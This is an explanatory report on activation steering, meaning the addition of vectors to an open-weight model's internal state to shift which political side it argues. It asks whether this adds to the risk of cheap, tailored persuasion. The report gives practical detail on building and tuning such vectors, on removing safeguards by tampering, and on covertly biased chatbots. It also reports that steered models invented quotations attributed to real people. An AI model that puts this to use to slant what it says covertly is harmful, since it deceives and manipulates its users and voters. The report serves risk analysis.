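# Viewpoint Steering of Open-Weight Language Models and the Risk of Cheap, Tailored Persuasion

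## Changing what a model argues without retraining it

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by adding a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the model's internal state while it runs. This leaves the trained model unchanged. Researchers developed the technique largely for benign purposes, such as making chatbots less toxic or less prone to agree with their users. Viewpoint steering uses the same technique to shift the position a model takes on a contested question.

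Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, changed what Llama 3.1 8B Instruct argued without retraining it. Meta lets anyone download this small model. Tam had it complete the same prompt, "Medicare for All would", and altered only some numbers on their way through the middle of the network. When steered to the left, the model described a fairer way to provide healthcare to all Americans, and when steered to the right, it predicted "a nightmare for taxpayers". The worry is that someone could do this on purpose and in bulk, and the question is how much that would add to the risk of mass persuasion.

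### From text to the next word

Most current chatbots run on a transformer, a kind of neural network that produces text one token at a time. A token is a short word or a fragment of a longer one. The model looks up a starting list of numbers for each token in the prompt and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, and each token's list is 4,096 numbers long at every layer.

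A layer does two jobs. Its attention module carries information between tokens, so that the numbers for "bank" can come to reflect an earlier mention of a river. Its other module, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, works on each token separately and often supplies facts, according to Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research into the workings of neural networks. Neither module overwrites what it receives. Each adds its output to the list:

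list after the layer = list before the layer + attention output + MLP output

The MLP reads the list after attention has added to it. This running total is the residual stream. Every token has its own, and *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) describes it as a shared channel through which the parts of the model pass information. An activation is the state of that list at one layer, for one token. The activation at layer 18, for example, is the token's starting list plus everything the modules in the first 18 layers have added. Steering adds a vector to this sum from outside, in the same way that a module adds its output, and the later layers read it along with the rest.

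After the last layer, the model converts the list of activations at the final token into a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. It uses the final token because each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. As *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) points out, no other position has access to the whole input. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. After "The minimum wage should be", a model might give "raised" a probability of 40% and "abolished" 2%. An essay's stance results from several hundred such choices, and a small, constant change to the activations can shift the probabilities in all of them.

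A model's weights are the numbers inside its attention modules and MLPs that determine what those modules do with a list of numbers. The model learns its weights in training, and they stay fixed while it runs, whatever text it processes. By contrast, it computes its activations afresh for each piece of text and normally discards them afterwards. Llama 3.1 8B has about eight billion weights, which fit on a memory stick. The activations Tam saved for 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress filled 6.6 terabytes.

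### Three ways to make a model take a side

A system prompt is a set of written instructions that whoever runs the model places before the conversation, such as "Write as a columnist opposed to rent control." Using one requires no access to the weights, so it also works on closed models that customers can reach only over the internet.

Fine-tuning trains a model further on examples of the desired behaviour, which changes its weights. To fine-tune a model, a user needs either its weights or a developer who keeps the weights in-house and sells fine-tuning as a service.

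Activation steering multiplies a steering vector by a number, called the steering strength, and adds the result to the model's residual stream. This doesn't change the weights, but it does require access to them, because in practice only someone who runs the model can change its activations.

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) described an early, very simple version of the last method in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*. They ran a model on the words "Love" and "Hate", subtracted the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations, and added the difference to the model's activations as it continued the sentence "I hate you because". With no training and only this one pair of words, the continuation became a declaration of love.

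Prompting, training and steering each have drawbacks, according to the comparison in *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (An, Park and colleagues, 2026). Prompts are simple and work on any model, but they give only indirect control, and a model may seem to follow an instruction without producing the requested property. Training gives strong, stable control but requires labelled data and computation, and the result is tied to one model. Steering avoids retraining, but someone has to find the right layer for each architecture, and the disturbance can make the text less fluent or the reasoning worse. Unlike fine-tuning, an operator can apply steering dynamically, as *TopoSteer* (2026) observes. The operator could therefore push a single copy of the model left in one conversation, right in the next and not at all in a third.

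Steering requires what *Genesis Steering* (2026) calls white-box access. A developer can therefore steer its own closed model, but everyone else can steer only models whose weights are public.

### What open release changes

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run on their own hardware. People often call such models "open source", but *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, uses "open-weight" for releases that leave out the training data and the training pipeline, as most do. It also stresses that a developer can open a closed model at any time but can never close it again.

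*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) illustrates the difference between closed and open-weight models with two examples from OpenAI. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then restored the previous version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not have done this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month. Developers also cannot monitor how people use downloaded copies, and anyone running a copy can easily switch off external filters on its inputs and outputs.

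The remaining protections are inside the weights, where a developer puts them through training or the choice of training data. They are vulnerable to tampering, meaning changes to a model's weights or activations that alter its behaviour against the developer's intention. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that safeguards are much easier to remove from open models than from closed ones, but adds that many users will have neither the skill nor the incentive to do so. Steering a model for a political purpose can also count as tampering if the developer trained it to stay neutral.

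There are still good reasons to publish weights. Tam's study depended on published weights, since nobody outside Meta could have examined the activations of a closed Llama.

### What would have to be true for steering to add risk

The worry is that an actor could download an open-weight model, make it argue any position, adapt the text to each audience, and pay almost nothing per message. Parts of this worry predate the widespread public use of chatbots. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023) predicted that expensive tactics such as personalised content would become cheaper, and that propagandists would write better for audiences whose language or culture they knew poorly. Tse and colleagues expect open weights to make large-scale persuasion campaigns cheaper and extend their reach, because a locally run model need not label its output.

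None of this depends on steering in particular. For steering itself to make matters worse, all of the following have to hold.

1. Steering controls the stance of open-ended text. A campaign needs posts, letters and replies that keep to its line on whatever subject comes up, which is a harder test than tilting the answer to a survey question. Barez and colleagues report that a vector built from one set of examples often weakens on related but distinct tasks.

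2. The text persuades people. Plenty of political writing is fluent, on message and without any influence on its readers.

3. Steering beats the easier alternatives. This looks doubtful from the outset. Olejnik (2025), in *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, gave four small models written descriptions of eight political characters, from far left to far right, and had them reply to threads from a Reddit debating forum, all on ordinary consumer hardware. Among 11,520 replies there was not one refusal. In experiments by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, several leading models argued for conspiracy theories simply because the researchers had instructed them to. One, GPT-5.2, almost always declined. But GPT-5.2 is closed, so an outsider could not steer it either. The opening for steering is narrower: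 open-weight models that refuse or water down a request made in words, and cases where a vector gives finer or steadier control than an instruction.

4. The saving matters to a campaign. People have to receive a message before they can accept it, a distinction on which Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, build their estimates of cost, and cheap text does nothing by itself to put a message in front of anyone. Russia's Internet Research Agency ran into this on Twitter in 2016. One per cent of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers could detect no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, who recount the episode, draw a less comforting lesson from it. They take it to show the limits of human labour, which AI could lift, and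 they note that the agency also wanted to spread distrust, a goal that a measure of opinion change would miss.

5. Detection and safeguards fail. *AmbiSteer* (2026) warns that steering may be harder to constrain than prompting because it acts on the activations directly. On the other side, Olejnik found the artificial characters so consistent from one thread to the next that the consistency could itself give them away.

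The implications of a failure depend on where it occurs. If a paragraph of instructions produces the same essays as a steering vector, steering adds nothing to the existing danger of model-written propaganda. If the essays don't persuade anyone, the method used to produce them hardly matters.

### Attempts, effects and two kinds of misuse

A persuasion attempt is text that argues for a position, whether or not it changes anyone's mind. A persuasive effect is the change in people's attitudes relative to a control group, measured in percentage points. If 50% of the control group back a policy and 58% of those who read the argument do, the effect is eight points. Much of the confusion on this subject comes from confusing the two. Olejnik's study covers only attempts. One of the four models that wrote the replies also scored all of them for how well they matched the assigned character. No human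 rated them, and Olejnik says the study did not measure persuasion.

Estimates of persuasion also depend on when the effect is measured. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), a set of large experiments on live conversations, the average effect of AI was 12.9 points straight after the conversation and 1.9 points when the researchers contacted the same people again later. An effect among paid participants who have agreed to read or chat also does not establish an effect on an electorate. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) reviews the experiments and accepts that they show AI out-persuading human experts, but finds no evidence of the same power outside them.

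A steered model could reach the public in two ways. The more familiar is text posted under false identities, so readers think a fellow citizen wrote it. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), a study of African information ecosystems, separates coordinated fake personas that people still direct from swarms of AI agents that keep their own identities, share information and adapt with some autonomy. It finds that the components for swarms are emerging, but that nobody has yet proved fully autonomous ones are widely used. In both cases, the actor supplies the text and must compete for attention using accounts that platforms may remove.

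The other way is a chatbot that its operator has covertly biased. An operator who already has users doesn't need to find an audience, and those users may come back every day. But most people open a chatbot for tasks like fixing a spreadsheet or planning a meal, so the topic the operator wants to argue about may rarely come up. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) tested this setting on 3,160 people with a chatbot that argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the topic arose naturally. Over eight weeks, the chatbot shifted opinion by the equivalent of one percentage point, compared with 21 points for a single openly persuasive conversation.

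The two settings also differ in who can test the model. Investigators of a false-identity campaign can examine only the posts and the accounts' behaviour, but anyone can question a suspect chatbot. This allows a black-box audit, which tests a deployed system using only its inputs and outputs. A company that steers its own closed model already has the weights, so open weights matter less in the chatbot case than they first appear to.

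## How a viewpoint direction is found and applied

To make a steering vector, a researcher collects two sets of text that differ, as far as possible, only in one trait. For a viewpoint, these might be arguments for and against the same policy. The researcher runs both sets through the model and finds the direction in its activations that separates them. The method relies on the linear representation hypothesis, which says that a model stores a trait roughly as a direction, so moving the activations along that direction produces more of the trait. The hypothesis holds well for some traits and poorly for others.

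### From contrasting texts to a direction

Turner and colleagues needed only one pair of prompts to make each vector. They made one vector from the word "weddings" and a blank prompt, and added it to the activations of GPT-2 XL, a small model from 2019. When they added it at the best layer, more than 90% of the completions mentioned weddings, compared with about 2% without steering.

A single pair also captures every accidental difference between its two prompts, such as length or wording. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023; usually cited in its conference version as Rimsky and colleagues, 2024) therefore averaged over hundreds of pairs. Each pair repeated one multiple-choice question, ending once with the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour and once with the letter of the opposite answer. One question, for example,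 was whether the model consented to a change that would make it use more slang. Because the two texts are identical except for the last letter, subtracting the activations of one from those of the other removes the topic and the phrasing.

Others have gathered their texts more loosely. MIT News' *Exposing biases, moods, personalities, and abstract concepts hidden in large language models* describes a search for a "conspiracy theorist" direction that used 100 prompts about conspiracies and 100 about other things. Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026), in *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, asked the model for its thoughts on 400 stock statements such as "Life is what you make of it." For half of them, they also told it to play a character, for instance someone afraid of marriage. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026),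 in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, had another language model write 500 texts that showed the trait. In some experiments, the contrasting texts were whatever the model produced from an empty prompt.

The model then reads every text while software saves its activation at a chosen layer and token, so that each text becomes one list of numbers. The most common way to turn these lists into a vector is a difference of means:

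v = average activation over texts with the trait − average activation over texts without it

Suppose activations had three numbers instead of 4,096. Two texts in favour of a policy give (1.2, 1.0, 0.4) and (0.8, 0.6, 0.6), which average (1.0, 0.8, 0.5). Two texts against it give (0.1, 0.9, 0.3) and (−0.1, 0.7, 0.7), which average (0, 0.8, 0.5). The difference is v = (1, 0, 0). The second and third numbers vary from text to text, perhaps with subject or tone, but their averages are the same on both sides, so they cancel out.

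The main alternative is a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict from an activation which set a text came from. It multiplies each number in the activation by a coefficient, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. Training adjusts the coefficients until the probabilities match the labels, and the final coefficients serve as the steering vector. This vector points in the direction that best separates the two sets, which may differ from the difference of means, the direction from the centre of one set to the centre of the other.

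In *Aggregate and conquer*, Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025) use a more flexible classifier, a recursive feature machine, which can also pick up patterns that a weighted sum can't capture. They train one at each layer, calculate the direction in which changing the activation would alter its prediction most, and use that direction as the layer's steering vector. The result is still one fixed list of numbers per layer, so vectors for different traits can be added together. They combined a vector for dishonesty with one for Shakespearean English and got output with both traits.

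### Adding the direction while the model writes

The steering itself is one line of arithmetic:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the activation that the model has computed, v is the steering vector, α is the steering strength, and h′ is the activation passed to the next layer. A negative α reverses the direction, so the same vector can steer toward either side of a question. Panickssery and colleagues add the vector at a single layer, for every token after the user's prompt. Beaglehole and colleagues add a vector at every layer, for every token. Both methods repeat the addition for each new token, so the steering continues throughout the answer.

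A toy model with two possible next words shows how this changes the text. Say the prompt is "The new tax will be a", and the activation at the last token is h = (0.2, 1.0, 0.5). Each word has its own output vector: (1, 0.5, 0) for "benefit" and (−1, 0.5, 0) for "burden". To score a word, the model multiplies the activation by the word's output vector, number by number, and adds up the results:

- benefit: 0.2 × 1 + 1.0 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.7
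- burden: 0.2 × (−1) + 1.0 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.3

The softmax formula turns scores into probabilities. With two words, the probability of "benefit" is 1 / (1 + e^−d), where d is the score of "benefit" minus the score of "burden". In the unsteered model, d is 0.4, which gives a probability of about 0.60, so "benefit" is slightly more likely than "burden".

Adding v = (1, 0, 0) with α = 1 changes the activation to (1.2, 1.0, 0.5). The scores become 1.7 for "benefit" and −0.7 for "burden", so the lead grows to 2.4 and the probability of "benefit" rises to 0.92. With α = −1, that probability falls to 0.17, and the model usually completes the same prompt with "burden".

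The direction matters as much as the strength. Adding (0, 0, 1) here would not change the gap between the two words' scores, because neither score depends on the third number. Adding (0, 1, 0) would not change it either, because it raises both scores equally. A real model chooses among many thousands of tokens, and the layers above the steered one process the altered activation before the tokens are scored. Those layers can strengthen the vector's effect, weaken it or turn it into a different one.

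### What a vector costs to make

*Science* published the later version of Beaglehole and colleagues' work in February 2026. According to UC San Diego's announcement, *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements*, finding a concept and steering towards it took fewer than 500 training samples and less than one minute on a single A100, a data-centre chip from 2020. The team did this for 512 concepts, ranging from a fear of buttons to a fondness for Boston, in open models such as Llama and DeepSeek. The method also worked in Chinese and Hindi. MIT News notes that the team's code is public.

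Making a vector was already cheap in 2023, when Panickssery and colleagues did it in less than five minutes on one graphics processor. It only requires running the model over some text, whereas fine-tuning also requires calculating how to change the weights, which takes more time and memory. Still, fine-tuning the same model on 1,000 examples took them ten minutes on two processors, so anyone who can afford to make a vector can also afford to fine-tune.

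The finished product is tiny. For a model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per layer, stored at two bytes each, a full set of vectors takes up

32 × 4,096 × 2 = 262,144 bytes, or 256 KB.

A vector for a single layer takes up 8 KB. The model's eight billion weights, stored at the same precision, take up about 16 GB, roughly 60,000 times as much as a full set of vectors, one for each layer. An operator could therefore store a thousand sets alongside one copy of the model with little extra space, and could email any of them as an attachment. The recipient would need the same model, though. A vector for Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 numbers, while Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, needs vectors with 2,304.

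The one-minute figure leaves out most of the work. Someone still has to choose the texts and find a layer and a strength that work, which in practice means generating whole answers at one setting after another and judging each of them. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) identifies this search as the resource-intensive part.

### Too weak and too strong

Fan and colleagues measured how narrow the useful range of steering strengths is. They steered three small models towards 150 concepts on 50 everyday prompts. They used vectors from both differences of means and probes, tested up to 45 strengths, and collected 1.4 million answers. A language model sorted the answers into those without the concept, those that showed it and still answered the prompt, and those that no longer made sense. Its labels agreed well with those of human annotators on a sample of 600 answers.

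As the strength rose, the share of answers without the concept fell steadily and the share of broken answers climbed, so successes rose at first and then declined. Over all strengths, only 11% to 23% of the answers succeeded, depending on the model and the method. A careful operator would do better, because that figure includes strengths that were bound to fail. But the right strength for one concept was often wrong for another, and some concepts went from no effect to gibberish within a small range. The strength needed also varied between set-ups. On two of the models, probe vectors needed about 20 times the strength of difference-of-means vectors. Formatting habits, such as using emojis or capital letters, were the hardest to induce. Personas, topics and the general framing of an answer, which are closer to a viewpoint, worked about twice as often.

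Taimeskhanov and colleagues explain this pattern mathematically, using a simplified transformer, and checked the predictions on eleven real models. As the strength grows, the probability of most words related to the target traces a bump, rising to a peak and then falling. A few words whose link to the target is strongest keep rising and eventually crowd out the rest. The toy model does the same if it has a third word, "miracle", with the output vector (2, −1.5, 0):

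| Steering strength | "benefit" | "burden" | "miracle" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 54% | 37% | 9% |
| 1 | 65% | 6% | 29% |
| 2 | 45% | under 1% | 55% |
| 4 | 10% | under 1% | 90% |

At a strength of 1, the model favours the policy in a sensible word. At 4, it writes "miracle" nine times out of ten.

At extreme strengths, the prompt has almost no effect on the output. A transformer rescales its activations to a standard length before it scores the possible next words. In the toy model, a strength of 100 turns h into (100.2, 1.0, 0.5), and rescaling this to length 1 gives about (1.00, 0.01, 0.005). Any other prompt would end up at almost the same point. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that a steered transformer also approaches a limit that doesn't depend on the prompt as the strength grows. When they steered real models very strongly towards joy, the most likely next words included "happiness",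 "ecstatic" and "laughter".

They also show that steering always makes a model worse at predicting ordinary text. For small strengths, the damage grows with the square of the strength α, so halving α cuts the damage to a quarter. Weak steering can therefore appear to do no damage. Panickssery and colleagues found no significant loss on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, when they used only moderate strengths. At larger strengths, both human readers and GPT-4 judged the writing to be worse.

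### Inputs that do not respond or move the wrong way

Even at a sensible strength, the average effect of steering can hide large differences between behaviours. When Panickssery and colleagues steered the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 towards accepting correction, the average probability of the matching answer rose from 0.57 to 0.83. For sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, the average probability fell from 0.63 to 0.60 when they steered towards the behaviour and to 0.56 when they steered away from it.

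Steering results also vary from one question to the next within a single behaviour. In the master's thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) reviews earlier experiments in which a vector worked on average but did nothing for some inputs and backfired on others. An occasional miss hardly matters when the goal is a slightly more cheerful chatbot. It would be a bigger problem for an operator pushing a political line, because a vector that backfires produces an argument for the other side. Someone would have to read the output or pay for an automatic check to catch it.

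Braun traced much of the unreliability of steering in one model, Llama 2 7B Chat, to disagreement among the training examples. Each contrasting pair has its own difference in activations, and the steering vector is the average of these differences. In the toy example above, the two differences are (1.1, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.9, −0.1, −0.1), which point in nearly the same direction, so the average represents both well. If the differences scatter, the average may represent few of them well. Across 36 sets of two-choice questions, steering was more reliable for behaviours whose pairs agreed more closely. A label such as "left-wing" could easily have this problem, since it covers positions on taxes, policing and immigration that need not share a direction.

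A vector can also have unintended effects. In *Auditing Emotion-Vector-Steered Political Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), vectors for positive emotions pushed answers to policy questions to the left, and vectors for negative emotions pushed them to the right. In the same study, a vector for a style of moral reasoning worked on one model, but a vector made the same way had no effect on another.

Some models can also recover from steering partway through an answer. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper, Servaes and colleagues (2026) steered Llama 3.3 70B towards irrelevant subjects, such as body positions during a maths question, and the model sometimes corrected itself and returned to the task. They tested only harmless distractions. A political slant on a political question is not off-topic, so it may not trigger the same correction.

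### Where the activations come from

Some of these failures are due more to how the researchers built the vector than to the model. In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) found that recording activations from text that displays a behaviour, the obvious way to get a vector for it, is among the worst options. They kept the method of steering fixed and varied only the source of the activations, on three open-weight models and four kinds of task, from mentioning coffee to answering angrily. Steering succeeded about 20% of the time when they averaged the activations over finished answers that showed the behaviour, and 48% of the time when they gave the model only the instruction and a question and recorded the activations at the last token before it began to answer.

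They conclude that the useful signal is present while the model prepares its next words, and that much of it is gone after the model has written them. To get a vector for dogs, for example, they would tell the model to write about dogs, start its answer for it with "Mornings feel easier when I see my", and record the activation at "my". Vectors from prompts of this kind worked better than those from the other sources on all three models.

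Davarmanesh and colleagues, who include a co-author of the *Science* paper, found that the choice of token matters even within those last few positions. Every prompt for a chat model ends with a few formatting tokens that mark the start of the model's turn. On Llama 3.1 8B, they tested the same 512 concepts, recording activations from one of these tokens at a time. About 75% of the fears were steerable with the marker that opens the header of the model's turn, but only about 10% were with the marker that closes it, one or two tokens later. For moods, the closing marker worked better, with 99% steerable compared with 73% for the opening marker.

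The earlier work used the closing marker throughout, which made 49% of all concepts steerable in this comparison. Davarmanesh and colleagues raised this to 78% by choosing, at each layer, the token with the highest attention to the instruction. Further changes to the training labels and the choice of layers raised it to about 95%, showing that hundreds of concepts that had looked impossible to steer only needed a better vector.

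This figure is much higher than Fan and colleagues' 11% to 23%, but the two measure different things. Davarmanesh and colleagues count the concepts they managed to steer, while Fan and colleagues count individual answers, across every steering strength they tried and on smaller models. An operator who needs thousands of usable texts should care about the share of good answers, which a count of steerable concepts doesn't measure.

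Some changes to the source matter little. Braun compared seven ways of phrasing the training prompts and got vectors that pointed in clearly different directions but worked about equally well. This suggests that more than one direction can produce the same behaviour, as long as the activations come from a suitable source. All seven phrasings used the same kind of two-choice question, so Braun tested a narrower range of sources than Ye and colleagues, who varied whether the text contained an answer.

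### Predicting what will steer

Several groups have looked for a way to tell in advance whether a vector will work. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, tested a simple idea: steering should work better when the two sets of activations lie far apart compared with how spread out each one is. They measure this with a signal-to-noise ratio:

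ratio = (distance between the two averages)² / (spread of one set + spread of the other)

The spread of a set is the average squared distance of its members from their average. In the toy example, the squared distance is 1 and the spreads are 0.09 and 0.06, so the ratio is nearly 7.

Across six models and 38 sets of questions, the ratio had a correlation of 0.76 with how strongly the models responded to steering, so it accounts for a little over half of the variation. To find out why, Bhattarai and Alhanai built artificial activations by mixing a known direction with random other features. The ratio was high mostly when the difference of means had recovered the true direction. This fits Braun's finding, since a vector that mixes the target with unrelated features is unreliable. However, the evidence is a correlation and comes from multiple-choice questions. Bhattarai and Alhanai didn't check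 whether vectors with a high ratio also leave free-form writing fluent.

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) instead tests whether the model already represents a concept in a form its output stage can convert into words. The test uses a technique called the logit lens, which converts a middle layer's activation into word scores as if it came from the last layer. A concept scores highly at a layer if the right word often ranks first. For 24 concepts on five models, a concept's best score at any layer predicted the strength of steering with a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91. For example, steering towards a given continent worked well, while steering towards odd or even numbers barely worked.

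The toy model shows why. Its output stage didn't use the third number, so a vector of (0, 0, 1) had no effect. Billa distinguishes three situations. If the output stage can read the concept, a difference of means works. If the concept is present in a more tangled form, a difference of means fails, but a more elaborate method might work. If the model hasn't represented the concept at all, no method can help.

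The test also casts doubt on the common practice of steering at the middle layer. In Gemma 2 2B, none of five types of factual knowledge was readable in the first 16 layers. Billa tried to steer prompts whose answer was London towards Paris. Steering at the middle layer had no effect, but steering at the late layer identified by the test changed the answers. Refusal, however, was already well separated at the middle layer of a small Llama model, so the best layer depends on what one wants to change. All of Billa's main tests concern a single next word, and it isn't obvious how to score an opinion that takes several paragraphs to express.

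It is unclear whether bigger models are easier to steer. In the *Science* paper, newer and larger models were more steerable. Billa found that steerability also rose with size in the Pythia family of research models, from 5 of 23 concepts in the smallest to 9 in the largest, but levelled off at about three billion parameters.

Such predictions could greatly reduce the computation needed to find settings that work. Billa found that scores from a model with 1.5 billion parameters predicted which concepts would steer successfully in Llama 3.1 8B almost as well as that model's own scores did, so someone could screen many candidates on a small machine. Fan and colleagues trained a classifier to predict, from the model's activations during the first few tokens of a steered answer, whether the result would be too weak, successful or incoherent. On concepts it had not seen in training, it reached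 an F1 score of about 0.7, where 1 would be perfect. Using it to choose the steering strength gave nearly the best achievable results with a small fraction of the usual computation, because most failed attempts could be stopped after a few words. Their 150 concepts were formats, styles, personas and topics, so a classifier for political positions would need to be tested separately.

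## What steered models write on political questions

A steering vector helps a campaign only if the steered model argues for the intended side. Published tests have mostly checked this on short essays, quiz answers and sentence completions.

### Short essays on nine issues

Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, measured ideology using scores that political scientists derive from voting records. The scores place every member of the US Congress on a scale from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). They had three open-weight models, each with about seven billion parameters, begin a statement by each of 552 politicians from the 2019–2021 Congress. They then trained probes to predict each politician's score from the activations of the attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention module. Llama 2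 7B has 1,024 heads, and the predictions from its best head had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the real scores. Without further training, the probes also ranked 400 news outlets from left to right with a correlation of 0.72 to 0.80, so they detected something broader than the names of lawmakers.

Kim and colleagues steered each model by adding the probes' coefficients to the outputs of between 16 and 96 heads as it wrote. They asked for statements on nine issues, including abortion, gun control, climate change and free speech, at seven steering strengths from −30 (liberal) to 30 (conservative). GPT-4o rated the slant of the resulting 1,134 short essays on a seven-point scale. As a check, three Democrats, four independents and three Republicans rated 21 of the essays, and their average ratings closely matched GPT-4o's.

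On average, steering moved the essays in the intended direction, but their slant followed the steering strength only loosely. With 64 or more heads steered, the correlation between steering strength and rated slant was 0.61 for Llama 2, 0.40 for Mistral and 0.38 for Vicuna. A correlation of 1 would mean that the ratings rose exactly in step with the strength. Steering was most reliable on immigration and abortion and least reliable on free speech and trust in science. Kim and colleagues suspect this is because people hold a wider range of positions on immigration and abortion. At strengths beyond 30 in either direction, fewer than 40% of the essays were coherent.

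The published samples are uneven in quality. Without steering, Llama 2 wrote in favor of a "comprehensive and humane approach" to immigration. At a steering strength of 20, it wrote in favor of immigration based on merit and on liberty rather than "socialism or globalism". At the same strength, its essay on same-sex marriage was too contradictory for a campaign to use unedited. The model first wrote that people should be able to marry anyone they choose, regardless of gender, and then that marriage should be between a man and a woman.

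### Shifts on a political quiz

Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, measured the political stance of seven open-weight models. They used the Political Compass Test, an online quiz of 62 statements, each with four possible answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The answers place the respondent on an economic axis (left to right) and a social axis (libertarian to authoritarian), both from −10 to 10. They gave each model the quiz in 14 languages, with 11 wordings of the instruction. Before any steering, larger models leaned further towards the libertarian left than smaller ones.

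They steered one of the seven, Llama 3.1 8B, using differences of means from 1,280 liberal and 1,280 conservative texts in English. In English, the model's average position moved towards the intended side under all 11 wordings. The same vectors also shifted its answers in Turkish, Romanian, Slovenian and French. Gurgurov and colleagues show the size of these shifts only as points on a plot, without figures. They do give figures for the answers that became useless because the model refused or wrote something irrelevant. At the highest strength they tested, the average number of useless answers out of 62 was:

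| Language | Unsteered | Steered conservative | Steered liberal |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| Slovenian | 0.0 | 0.0 | 11.5 |
| French | 8.2 | 10.5 | 10.3 |
| Turkish | 0.6 | 0.0 | 30.2 |
| Romanian | 2.9 | 37.1 | 34.5 |

In Romanian, steering in either direction made more than half of the quiz answers unusable. Someone who wanted to reach voters abroad could therefore reuse an English vector, but might have to discard much of the output. Lower strengths did less damage in some cases. For example, steering Romanian answers to the left at a strength of 20 made only 2.2 of them unusable.

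Nadeem, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Beyond Borders*, used steering for the opposite purpose, to make models more neutral. They had two models of about seven billion parameters, one from Mistral and one from DeepSeek, respond to the quiz statements in two or three sentences. A classifier scored each response from −10 (left or libertarian) to 10 (right or authoritarian). Their method first aligns the activations for different languages so that one vector works for all of them. It then steers more strongly when the model's next-word predictions are more certain.

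The average lean shrank in all 32 languages with listed scores. Portuguese went from −2.49 to −0.78, English from −1.10 to −0.37 and Zulu from 2.62 to 0.90. The mean absolute lean across languages fell by two thirds, from about 0.92 to 0.31. This is the clearest numerical evidence that steering can shift political answers in many languages at once. But the shifts are small on a 20-point scale, and no language's average switched sides.

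A model with strong opinions can also average near zero, because a firm answer to the left and an equally firm one to the right cancel out. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) hypothesizes that the smallest models often score near the centre because their answers barely depend on what the statements mean.

Steering can change a model's score on a political quiz without changing its ideology. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) tested a vector meant to stop a model from simply agreeing with its users, using both sides of each question. On evenly balanced matters of opinion, the model's agreement with one side fell by 92% and with the other by 75%. The vector had made the model more disagreeable in general, but testing only one side would have made this look like a change in a specific opinion.

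### A partisan direction learned from tweets

Tam started with tweets that members of Congress posted between September 2016 and February 2023. When Tam asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct which party a tweet's author belonged to, its answers were correct 64.4% of the time. The model's activations contained much more information about party. Tam trained a probe at every layer to tell Republican from Democratic tweets, and the probe at layer 18 reached an AUC of 0.945.

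AUC ("area under the curve") is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen Republican tweet higher than a randomly chosen Democratic one. Suppose two Republican tweets score 0.9 and 0.4, and two Democratic tweets score 0.5 and 0.1. The Republican tweet scores higher in three of the four possible pairs of one Republican and one Democratic tweet, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

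The AUC was as low as 0.53 in the model's earliest layers, passed 0.92 at layer 14, and rose only slightly after that. Tam chose layer 18 because the partisan direction is stable by then and enough layers remain for a change to spread through the computation. A plain difference of means, the most common way to make a steering vector, reached an AUC of only 0.715 at the same layer.

A high AUC shows that a direction separates the two parties' tweets, but adding that direction to the activations may still not change what the model writes, so evidence of control has to come from the generated text. Kim and colleagues found heads in the later layers of Llama 2 that predicted ideology almost as well as the best heads. Yet steering only layers 22 to 32 had no effect on the slant of the essays (a correlation of −0.02), while steering the earlier layers gave a correlation of 0.54.

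### Checking the completions against the steering

Tam wrote 150 unfinished sentences on issues that divide the two parties and had the model complete them while steering it left or right. The added vector was 15% to 30% as long as the activation itself. Tam reports "systematic and predictable changes" of three kinds. Some completions reversed the model's stance, some kept the content but changed the register to suit the other party, and some included invented quotations attributed to real people.

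The reversal is clearest on the minimum wage. When steered left, the model cited a study by the left-leaning Economic Policy Institute in which a $15 minimum wage raised the earnings of 41 million workers. When steered right, it cited the libertarian Cato Institute's figure of $1,200 a year for the cost to the average family.

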